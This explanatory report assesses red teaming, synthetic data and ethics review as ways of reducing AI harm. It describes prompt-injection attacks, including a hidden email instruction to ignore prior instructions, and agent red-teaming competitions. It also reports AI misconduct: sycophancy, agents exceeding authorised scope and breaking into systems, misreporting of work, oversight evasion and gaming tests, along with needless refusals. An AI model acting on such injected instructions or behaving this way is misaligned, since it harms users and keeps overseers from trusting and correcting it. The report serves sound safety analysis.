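# How well red teaming, synthetic training data, ethics review and similar methods reduce harm from AI

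## The methods and what each is meant to do

Three of the best-known methods AI developers use to keep their systems from causing harm are red teaming, synthetic training data and ethics review. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that its weaknesses can be found and fixed. Synthetic training data is training text written by an AI model, whereas older practice relied on text collected from people. In ethics review, people examine a planned study, product or release and judge whether it is acceptable. Red teaming produces information, training on synthetic data produces a changed model, and ethics review produces a decision.

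### How developers make a language model

Most of the evidence on these methods concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which together determine what text it produces in response to a user's text. Training adjusts the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field guided by more than 100 experts, divides the work into stages. Developers first collect and clean text from across the internet. In pretraining, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably give helpful answers, because it continues the text it is given and a helpful answer is only one possible continuation.

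Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and shapes the model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good replies. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own replies and the training process rewards the better ones, often based on human raters' preferences. These later stages need far less computing power than pretraining but a great deal of human labour, which is one reason developers have turned to synthetic data. The developer then builds the model into a product. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A safety measure can therefore act on the training text, the model's weights, the software around the model, or the company that decides whether to release it.

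### Misuse and misaligned behaviour

Harm can start with the user or with the model. Misuse means that a person sets out to do harm and employs the system as a tool. A red team at Microsoft, whose work Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe, built a working example: the testers talked a language model into accepting a scammer's objective, then connected it to speech software so that it could hold a persuasive conversation with a victim. Misaligned behaviour means that the model itself acts against the intentions or standards of its developer, whoever is at the keyboard. (A model can also give a bad answer because it is ignorant or unreliable, and Bengio and colleagues use the wider word "malfunction" for any failure to work as intended.)

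The right remedy depends on whether the harm comes from the user's intent or the model's failure. Checking users' identities may keep out a scammer, but it doesn't help an honest user whom the chatbot misleads. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, involves both a user who intends harm and a model that fails to refuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful content is probably worse when a well-meaning user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts the same content. They also complain that most safety research assumes an attacker.

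### What separates red teaming from benchmarks and penetration tests

Red teaming came to AI from cybersecurity, and the Microsoft team, set up in 2018, at first looked for conventional security flaws. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. For each operation, the testers specify the system, the person they are imitating, the techniques they use, the weakness those techniques exploit and the harm that would follow. They prefer to start with the harm and work backwards. If the system is an assistant that summarises a user's email, the harm might be that the user clicks a malicious link. The testers would then imitate a scammer and send an email with hidden instructions for the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show the link. The weakness is that language models have difficulty distinguishing their operator's instructions from the material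 they are reading.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored in a standard way. It makes models easy to compare, but it can measure only the harms its writers thought of. A red team takes more human effort but may find a kind of harm nobody had listed, which can then become the subject of a new benchmark. Automation has made the two harder to tell apart. Microsoft's tool PyRIT, for example, generates variations on a prompt, runs known attacks and scores the answers in bulk. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a critique of how researchers compare red-team results, places such automated approaches on a blurred line between red teaming and benchmarking. A rough rule that still works in most cases is that only a benchmark has to stay the same from one model to the next.

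In penetration testing, authorised experts simulate a cyberattack on a computer system or network, usually to find out whether an intruder can gain access to something. A penetration test could therefore pass a chatbot that encourages a user to self-harm, which is a serious failure even though nobody has broken in. Red teaming and penetration testing still overlap. Microsoft's red team once found that a video-processing product relied on an outdated component through which an attacker could reach internal resources, and any competent penetration tester might have reported the same flaw. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls for the two disciplines to merge. It would count a red-team scenario as a penetration-test finding once the testers show a feasible route by which an adversary could influence the system, and connect the resulting behaviour to a failure of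 the system's operational purpose.

Neither kind of test fixes the problems it finds. Microsoft's red team is responsible only for identifying risks, and the product teams have the resources to address them.

### What counts as synthetic training data

To use synthetic data for safety, developers typically write down how they want a model to behave, have an AI model produce examples that fit the description, and fine-tune on those examples. If the examples come from a stronger model than the one being trained, the procedure is a form of distillation. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. In a variant called synthetic document training, developers train the model on AI-written documents about how it should behave before training it on conversations.

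Human-written examples can have the same form as synthetic ones, a question followed by a good reply, and enter training in the same way. The two differ in cost, quantity and the kinds of mistakes they contain. Data filtering, by contrast, removes text from the training data. Developers use it mainly to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists two weaknesses in its report on mitigations. Much of this knowledge, on pathogens for instance, also makes a model useful to medicine, and a model may combine harmless-looking pieces of information into a dangerous ability.

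Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also generated synthetic data to train its Constitutional Classifiers, separate programs that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The data improved this filter without changing the chatbot's own weights. If a company says only that it "uses synthetic data for safety", readers therefore can't tell which part of the system changed.

### How ethics review differs from compliance and audit

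Ethics reviewers may approve a plan, reject it or attach conditions, such as restricting a product to adults. An ethics board is a standing body that does this work for an organisation, and its powers may be advisory or binding. Legal compliance is narrower than ethics review. A company's lawyers check whether any rule forbids the release, while an ethics reviewer can object to a lawful product, for example because it encourages lonely people to confide in a machine for hours a day.

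Bengio and colleagues define an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system conforms to standards, policies or procedures. These must be written down beforehand. An auditor may find that a company followed its release policy exactly, while an ethics board reviewing the same release may conclude that the policy is too lax. In a third-party audit, the assessors are independent of the company. Many people use the term for outside assessments of a model as well as for checks on paperwork.

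### A chatbot and a distressed user

Suppose a chatbot might give dangerous advice to someone who is thinking of suicide. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that rate still holds for the billion weekly users OpenAI claimed in September 2026, it comes to about 1.5 million people a week.

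Red teaming is meant to find a chatbot's faults. Microsoft's red teamers did this by playing the user in long conversations, as a person who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or spoke of self-harm. They are working with psychologists, sociologists and doctors to write guidelines that set out the scenario, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and the harm that each risky reply might do. A company can also search for faults through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting them. These methods give the company a set of conversations that went wrong, but they don't change how the chatbot behaves.

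Training is meant to change the model's behaviour. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, had outside clinicians check its approach, retrained the model and measured again. Some of the clinicians wrote ideal replies themselves. With synthetic data, a model would write such replies from the same guides, possibly many thousands of them. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated grading found that the new version of GPT-5 complied with the company's standards 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared the new version with the older GPT-4o counted 52% fewer undesired answers across 630 responses. OpenAI chose the difficult conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the remaining 9% is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would get one. The clinicians agreed with one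 another only 71–77% of the time, which limits how precise any such score can be.

Testing cannot settle whether 91% is good enough for release, because the answer depends on who will use the chatbot, what they would use otherwise and how much harm a bad reply does. Ethics review is meant to make that judgement. A dispute over ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that OpenAI launched in August 2026, shows what it involves. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, an outside evaluation from the charity Common Sense Media, used more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. It required a score of 95% on each of the five harms the institute considers most severe, and ChatGPT fell short on three. The institute called the risk unacceptable for anyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to pause its marketing, but could not enforce the request. A review board with binding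 powers could have withheld the product.

Some bad replies will get through, so other measures have to catch them while the model is in use. Input and output filters scan what users type and what the model answers, and block or flag what looks dangerous. Because dangerous messages are rare, even an accurate filter can raise mostly false alarms. OpenAI put the share of messages with signs of suicidal thinking at 0.05%, or 500 in a million. A filter that caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would raise 495 correct alarms and 9,995 false ones per million messages, so about one alarm in 21 would be real. Human reviewers then have to sort the alarms, and according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the tiny group at OpenAI with that task cannot keep up. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to take account of signs of distress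 earlier in a conversation, since they may change the meaning of a request that looks ordinary alone.

Alerts to parents are another late safeguard. When testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating from more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents, no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts that had held such conversations for weeks. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) adds that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. The institute gets some of its funding from the AI industry, including makers of products it tests, but says it keeps full editorial control. Incident reporting is the practice of documenting and sharing failures that reach users, so that the developer and others can learn from them. Developers generally combine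 several of these measures, a strategy known as defence in depth.

### One name for many activities

Comparing the methods requires knowing what each name covers, which is surprisingly hard to say for red teaming. The broadest attempt to sort out the vocabulary is *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It covers 13 frameworks that governments, standards bodies and research organisations published between 2023 and 2025. The researchers extracted 831 mitigations, meaning actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk, and sorted all but 16 of them into four categories with 23 subcategories.

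| Category | Mitigations | Share | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) |

In this taxonomy, red teaming falls under testing and auditing, the subcategory with the most entries. Training a model on synthetic data so that it behaves better would come under model alignment, which has nine entries. Ethics review has no subcategory of its own, and its work is spread over board oversight, release decisions and the assessment of effects on society. The counts reflect how often the frameworks mention a measure, not how widely companies use it, and the taxonomy does not assess whether any of the measures work.

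Saeri and colleagues found that the frameworks use the term "red teaming" widely but differ on who is responsible for it, what it involves and how it reduces risk. They cite *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024), a survey of industry cases and research that reached a similar conclusion and warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also reports no consensus on its scope, structure or assessment criteria.

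The chatbot example shows why these methods are hard to compare. One company hires psychologists to spend a week playing distressed users. Another runs a program that tries 10,000 known jailbreaks on the model overnight, and a third offers the public a reward for breaking the product. All three can truthfully report that they red teamed the chatbot. The psychologists may learn that it reinforces a user's despair over a long conversation, which the program would probably miss, but they could not measure its resistance to known attacks as the program can. An average over the three would not describe any of them. Expert surveys have the same problem, because some experts asked to rate "red teaming" will have the psychologists in mind and others the program. Many of the 831 entries also don't specify which risk they address, so even two well-defined measures may not share a risk on which to compare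 them.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (July 2025), an earlier version of the taxonomy, proposed splitting up the overcrowded category that groups red teaming with audits, benchmarks and bug bounties. It suggested recording whether a test takes place before or after release, whether insiders or outsiders conduct it, and whether it examines technical capabilities, compliance with safety rules or effects on society.

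## What it means for a safety method to work

When a company says its red teaming "worked", it could mean that the testers found many faults or that fewer people came to harm. The claim is ambiguous even if the company reports exactly how many testers took part and how many hours they spent. Companies usually have much better evidence about the faults, and readers easily mistake it for evidence about the harm.

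### Efficacy, effectiveness and the counterfactual

Medical researchers distinguish a treatment's efficacy, which is how well it works in a controlled trial, from its effectiveness, which is how well it works in ordinary practice. Patients in a trial are carefully chosen and take every pill, while patients in ordinary practice may forget their pills or have other illnesses. Likewise, the efficacy of an AI safety method in a developer's tests may be quite different from its effectiveness among real users.

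OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, reports about as good a safety result as one could hope for. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI ran the older model without the safeguards that surround it in the product, so 48% probably overstates how often users would have met the behaviour. The 0% could understate how often GPT-6 Astra would do this in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, and a model that behaved well only because it recognised the test would also score 0%.

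The fall from 48% to 0% is an observed change. It doesn't show how much any one method contributed, because OpenAI changed the pretraining, the reinforcement learning and the alignment work between the two models. A method's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Isolating that effect would mean training the same model twice, once with the method and once without. Outside the laboratory, the counterfactual also depends on what people do next. If a chatbot refuses to help a scammer, who then gets the same text from a freely downloadable model, the refusal has prevented very little, although the company will record a blocked attack.

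A safety method can also make a model less useful. A chatbot that refused every request would never give dangerous advice, but it would be useless. A more common problem is needless refusal, where a model turns away a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. For example, a nurse who asks which dose of a painkiller is lethal might get the number of a crisis line instead of an answer. When OpenAI tested "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT take account of earlier signs of risk, it found no meaningful user preference in everyday chats between replies with and without them. That is reassuring about everyday chats, but refusals of unusual requests like the nurse's would barely change an average over them.

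### Reach, uptake and remedy

A simple product keeps finding faults apart from reducing harm:

share of harm prevented = reach × uptake × remedy

Reach is the share of the hazard that the method covers, weighted by the harm each part would cause. Uptake is the chance that somebody acts on what the method produces. Remedy is the share of the harm that this action removes.

Suppose that a chatbot would cause harm in 1,000 conversations a month, and that its developer can hire one of two red teams. All the numbers here are invented. The first team finds faults that account for 90% of the harm, but it delivers a 200-page report a week before launch, and the engineers deal with only a fifth of it. The second team finds faults that account for 40% of the harm, but its testers sit beside the engineers, who act on 80% of what they hear. In both cases, a fix removes half of the harm its fault caused.

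| Red team (invented numbers) | Reach | Uptake | Remedy | Harm prevented | Conversations a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent, mostly ignored | 90% | 20% | 50% | 9% | 90 |
| Mediocre, mostly heeded | 40% | 80% | 50% | 16% | 160 |

The mediocre team prevents nearly twice as much harm. If the excellent team found everything, it would prevent only 10 more harmful conversations a month, whereas getting the engineers to act on 40% of its report would prevent 90 more. The product can't exceed its smallest factor, so a company that already finds most of its faults should probably spend any extra money on fixing them.

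The same arithmetic applies to methods that don't look for faults. For training on synthetic data, reach is the share of harmful situations to which the training is relevant, and uptake is close to 100% once the developer releases the retrained model. For an ethics board, reach depends on which products it reviews, and uptake depends on whether the company has to follow its decisions.

Each factor has to measure harm, not the number of faults. If a red team finds ten faults, one of which causes 90% of the damage, and the engineers fix the nine easy ones, they can report that they acted on 90% of the findings while 90% of the damage remains. The product of the factors also includes harm that would have been prevented anyway. If user complaints would have led the company to fix the faults behind 100 of those 160 conversations just as soon, the mediocre team's counterfactual effect is 60 conversations.

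### Two release decisions at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of their interests. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI describes how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

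OpenAI had checked the update in several ways. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally gave good results. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. Those who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that it felt slightly off, but they were thinking more of its tone and style than of sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good test results and launched the update.

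The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the incident.

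The testers had some reach, since they noticed a symptom, but they prevented nothing because uptake was zero. Sharper testers might still have helped, because "this model flatters people who are in a bad way" is harder to overrule than "this feels off", so reach and uptake aren't independent. Watching the model in use did reduce harm, because it led to the rollback. Listening to the testers would therefore have spared users four or five days of a sycophantic ChatGPT. That is a lot across 500 million people, though the benefit would have been much larger if OpenAI had otherwise never noticed the problem.

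OpenAI now calls the launch "the wrong call", though that is easier to see in hindsight. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and it did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If they often had, always heeding them would hold back many harmless updates. OpenAI nevertheless promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

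In the spring of 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. In September 2026, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. The model had been due to appear in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model was less lazy than before but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it told users about its work. The Wall Street Journal reported that internal tests had found more deception than in the model's predecessor. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reported that the model had done worse on two evaluations, one of authorised scope and one of how it reported its actions.

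This time OpenAI acted fully on the test results, but it is unclear how much harm cancelling the release prevented. The public avoids any harm that GPT-6.1 Astra would have done to it, but continues to use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has warned can at times evade human oversight. The harm prevented is therefore the difference between the harm the two models would do. Cancelling a release also doesn't stop staff from using the model inside the company, which can harm people outside it. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents accessed American and Australian government websites in ways it had not intended, although IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) notes that the press reports do not link those incidents to GPT-6.1 Astra.

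Users seem to have lost little by the delay. They waited some weeks for an improvement, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. How much harm the wait prevented is unknown. Jain's published remarks contain no scores, and even exact scores on staying within scope would have to be converted into numbers of files deleted or systems entered.

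### What 170 clinicians could measure

OpenAI came closer to measuring harm in its work on distressed users, whose results include those for conversations about suicide. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part, drawn from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Their work included rating and analysing the model's replies and giving general advice. OpenAI released the retrained model on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

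OpenAI then measured the improvement in three ways. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o. An automated grader scored the new and previous versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind. The company also estimated how often replies fell short of its standards in real traffic. The table shows how much unsatisfactory replies fell by each measure. The percentages for automated grading are calculated from the compliance scores OpenAI published.

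| Kind of conversation | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o | Automated grading, against previous GPT-5 | Estimate in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% (677 replies) | 89% (from 73% unsatisfactory to 8%) | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (630 replies) | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% (507 replies) | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | about 80% |

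OpenAI's headline claim of a 65–80% reduction matches its estimates for real traffic, but the clinicians saw a smaller improvement in every category. This may be partly because they compared the new model with a different predecessor. A more worrying possibility is that the model learned to satisfy OpenAI's written guides without improving as much by psychiatrists' standards, since OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to define a good reply for the automated grader. The published figures can't separate these explanations. The clinicians' ratings still deserve the most weight, because clinicians can notice bad replies that the guides don't cover.

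The estimates for real traffic also have weaknesses. OpenAI was adding other safeguards over the same period, so the 65% change observed for self-harm may have several causes. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in roughly 0.01% of messages, and OpenAI warns that at such low rates, small differences in measurement can greatly change the result.

All three measures count replies. They don't track whether users slept better, called a crisis line, told a friend or attempted suicide. A desperate person may feel dismissed by a reply that meets every guideline, and a clumsy reply may still help by keeping someone talking until the worst has passed. Much better replies probably do some good, but these measures can't show how much. A 65% drop in bad replies could reduce harm by 30% or by only 3%.

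Measuring outcomes directly would be difficult even for OpenAI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 distressed users would attempt suicide in a given month and that better replies would cut this by a tenth. A randomised trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting this effect at the 5% significance level would need about 1.5 million people in each group. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but OpenAI would have to find out what happened to participants after they closed the app and justify giving half of them replies it believed were worse.

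### Grades of evidence

Evidence for a safety method falls into roughly four grades. Expert opinion, including most expert surveys, is the weakest because the experts may never have seen the method tried, but it is quick to gather and sometimes the only evidence available. A laboratory test, such as one that measures attack success rate, shows how a model behaved on chosen inputs but not why. A controlled comparison tests the same model with and without the method, which identifies the cause under test conditions. Measurement in use is the strongest evidence if it includes a comparison group. Without one, it shows only that something changed, and a careful laboratory comparison may be a better guide to whether the method caused the improvement.

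By this ranking, the clinicians' ratings are a laboratory test with expert judges, and the estimates for real traffic are measurement in use without a comparison group. The A/B test of April 2025 had the strongest design of anything OpenAI has reported here, with real users and a comparison group. Its result was misleading because it measured what people liked, while a few testers' hunches, the lowest grade of evidence, were right. The ranking therefore holds only between studies that measure the same outcome, since a study of user satisfaction doesn't measure harm, however many users it has.

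How much evidence is enough depends on the decision it informs. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench useless measures if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes requiring stricter evidence for a safety claim the more severe and harder to reverse the possible failure is. That seems right, and it means that delaying a release should take less evidence than going ahead with it. For example, a vague feeling that the GPT-4o update was off could reasonably have delayed it by a week, but an equally vague feeling that it was fine should not have been enough to release it to 500 million people.

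Evidence of any grade is worth more once someone without a stake in the result has checked it. OpenAI produced all of its figures above by testing its own products. Outside checks can be less favorable, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens was. They seem to be rare in research. Navaie coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, three of them on red teaming and safety evaluation, and found that none mentioned an outside check of its main result, whether a replication by another team, an audit or a red-team exercise, though nine discussed their own limitations. In a separate audit of eight papers, which tested whether a scoring scheme for such research was workable, the papers scored near zero on structured, quantified accounts of the remaining uncertainty.

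Navaie coded only ten papers, a very small sample, and did so alone. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with independent checks runs from 0% to 27.8%, and Navaie concludes that the practice cannot be common. But the interval accounts only for sampling error, and counting citations in the original paper misses some checks because other teams usually replicate a result after the paper is published and can no longer cite them. Navaie is now extending the study to at least 30 papers, with a second coder.

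## Red teaming: how failures are sought and what is done about them

Outsiders often do much of the attacking in red teaming. Companies bring in specialists to attack a model before its release, and public competitions draw hundreds or thousands of people who attack models for prize money. How much good this does depends on which parts of the system the testers can reach and on whether anyone fixes the flaws they find.

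### One exercise from start to finish

Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran a three-week public competition with several AI developers and with government institutes from Britain and the United States. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition in detail. Testers attacked agents, models that can act using software tools, in 41 invented scenarios.

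The organisers defined the harm and the attacker in advance, so every tester had the same definition of success. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. The harm is that the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, so the user misses the deadline. The attacker is a stranger who can email the user but has no other access to the assistant. Feffer and Sinha, who drew up a list of questions for red teams, would also have the team explain in advance why it chose this weakness over others and how much risk it would accept.

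In the competition, 464 people competed for a share of $40,000. A web page showed them the conversation up to the moment of the attack and the exact action they had to provoke. The organisers hid the names of the 13 models and shuffled their order so that people wouldn't all attack the same one. Real attackers usually know much less about their target, though they may adapt over several exchanges, which the rules didn't allow. The success rates therefore don't reliably predict how often real attacks succeed.

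Testers could see how the agent responded to an attack before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634. In most scenarios an attack had to pass two judges: a program that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model that scored whether the agent's final reply left the user unaware of it. The judges passed 8,648 attacks, which is 13% of submissions and 3% of attempts. Judging the action was fairly easy, since a program can check whether, for example, an email was marked as read. A chatbot's advice to a distressed user is much harder to judge, as OpenAI found when its clinicians often disagreed.

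After the competition, the organisers gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones. They gave the British and American institutes the full set. They published only 95 attacks, because a complete list would also have helped criminals. All 95 had worked on one openly available model and on none of the closed ones.

Fixing the faults was then up to the labs. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes a method in which one model generates attacks and the company fine-tunes another on the results to make it resist similar attacks. The company can then repeat the cycle with new attacks. Feffer and Sinha found that published exercises mostly proposed more training of this sort and rarely mentioned other remedies, such as monitoring inputs and outputs or keeping the model out of some uses.

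The last step is to test again with new attacks as well as old ones, because a model may learn to resist the old ones and little else. Dziemian and colleagues point to defences that stopped every attack in a fixed test but failed easily against attackers who adapted. The researchers kept 2,679 successful attacks as a benchmark and hope to hold new competitions every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models.

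### Experts, crowds, public events and programs

Domain experts can recognise a dangerous answer that looks unremarkable to anyone else. Anthropic has worked with Thorn on child safety and with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on elections, and specialists in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons test its models for national security risks. Some experts get a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Domain experts are few, and their time is expensive. Feffer and Sinha examined six published exercises on models such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and early versions of Claude. Two of these lasted six or seven months before release.

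In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic hired crowdworkers to attack research models. Anthropic says it let them decide what to try instead of assigning specific threats. The researchers published all 38,961 attacks so that others could test their own models with them. According to Feffer and Sinha, however, some testers with limited time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce, so the attacks probably cover a narrower range of harms than one would expect from their number. Stricter instructions would have spread the effort more evenly, but they also steer testers towards harms the organisers have already thought of.

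The following year, the hacker conference DEF CON held what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. Thousands of people of all ages, many without technical training, attacked models from Anthropic and other labs. Each participant had time for only one task, and crowd testers of this period typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Harms that take longer to provoke may therefore have gone untested, even with thousands of participants. The event introduced many people to red teaming, and Anthropic praised their creativity.

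Automated red teaming uses a program to attack the target system. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) describes the usual design, in which one language model writes an attack, another evaluates the target's response, and the evaluation guides the next attack. This is cheaper than a human panel and can produce far more test cases, but it finds only failures that the evaluator can detect. An evaluator trained on a collection of insults, for example, may miss a polite reply that gives terrible medical advice.

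| Who attacks | Most likely to find | Most likely to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | Dangerous answers that only a specialist would recognise | Harms outside their field | Months of scarce people's time |
| Paid crowds | Many examples of common harms | Harms that take hours to provoke | Hourly wages |
| Public events and competitions | Attacks the developer had not thought of | Harms for which the organisers wrote no scenario | Prizes, staff and judging |
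| Programs | Variations on known weaknesses | Harms the automatic evaluator can't recognise | Computing power and set-up |

Language also affects what a team finds, because a team that speaks only English can't notice that a model gives worse answers in Tamil. Anthropic said in 2024 that it did most of its red teaming in English and from an American perspective. It had begun to widen this with a project in Singapore that tested models in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay.

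### Manual and automated attempts compared

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, compared manual and automated attacks on AI models. They analysed 214,271 attempts on Crucible, a website where users try to make protected models reveal a secret or break some other rule. Over 400 days, 1,674 users took on 30 challenges. Users solved a challenge 47.6% of the time when they worked by hand and 69.5% of the time when they used a program for at least part of the work.

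The gap looks large, but users chose whether to automate, and those who can write a program are probably more skilled than the average visitor and more determined to win. Only about 5% of the attempts to solve a challenge involved a program. Differences in difficulty between the challenges don't seem to explain the gap, since the automated success rate was higher on 25 of the 30, although on many of these only a few users had automated anything.

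Mulla and colleagues also had to infer from users' behaviour who was using a program. One of their starting rules counted any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, so the comparison is partly between people who kept going and people who gave up. Automated sessions contained 472.5 attempts on average, against 8 for manual ones. People who solved a challenge by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 minutes for those who automated. The comparison of times is also skewed, because hardly anyone would write a program for a puzzle they can solve in a minute or two.

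The study shows that persistence helps, and programs are good at it. In one automated session, the program failed 613 times before it succeeded, and few people would have kept trying for that long. But every challenge on Crucible stated its goal in advance, so the study didn't test whether programs can discover a kind of harm nobody had listed. Mulla and colleagues also work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and sells red-teaming tools. They recommend that people come up with the ideas and programs try out the variations. This is sensible advice, but a comparison that randomly assigned testers to the two methods would support it much better.

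### The 2025 agent competition

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sponsored a still larger competition in March and April 2025 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attack attempts on agents built from 22 models, in 44 scenarios. Automated judges first decided whether an attack had worked, and human experts from AISI reviewed appeals.

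More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, or about 3.4% of attempts. When the organisers counted by session, in which a tester might make many attempts, the average success rate was 12.7%. They then ran 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20–60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in nearly all of them. The same competition therefore produced figures from 3.4% to nearly 100%, depending on how success was measured. For someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a bank account, the higher figure is more relevant, because an attacker can usually try again.

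Success also depended heavily on how testers reached the agent. Attacks made by chatting with it succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for instructions placed in material the agent would read, such as a web page. For forbidden actions rather than forbidden words, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two routes didn't cover exactly the same scenarios. Still, a red team that could only chat with these agents might well have reported that they were several times safer than they were.

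In the later competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those rates can't show whether agents had become safer since the spring of 2025, because the rules had changed and attackers now had to hide what they had done from the user. In both competitions, more capable models were not reliably harder to break. In the later one, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. Testers were still finding new attacks at the same pace when time ran out, which suggests that many remained to be found. A few very skilled people had an outsized influence on the results, so a slightly different group of entrants could have produced noticeably different rates.

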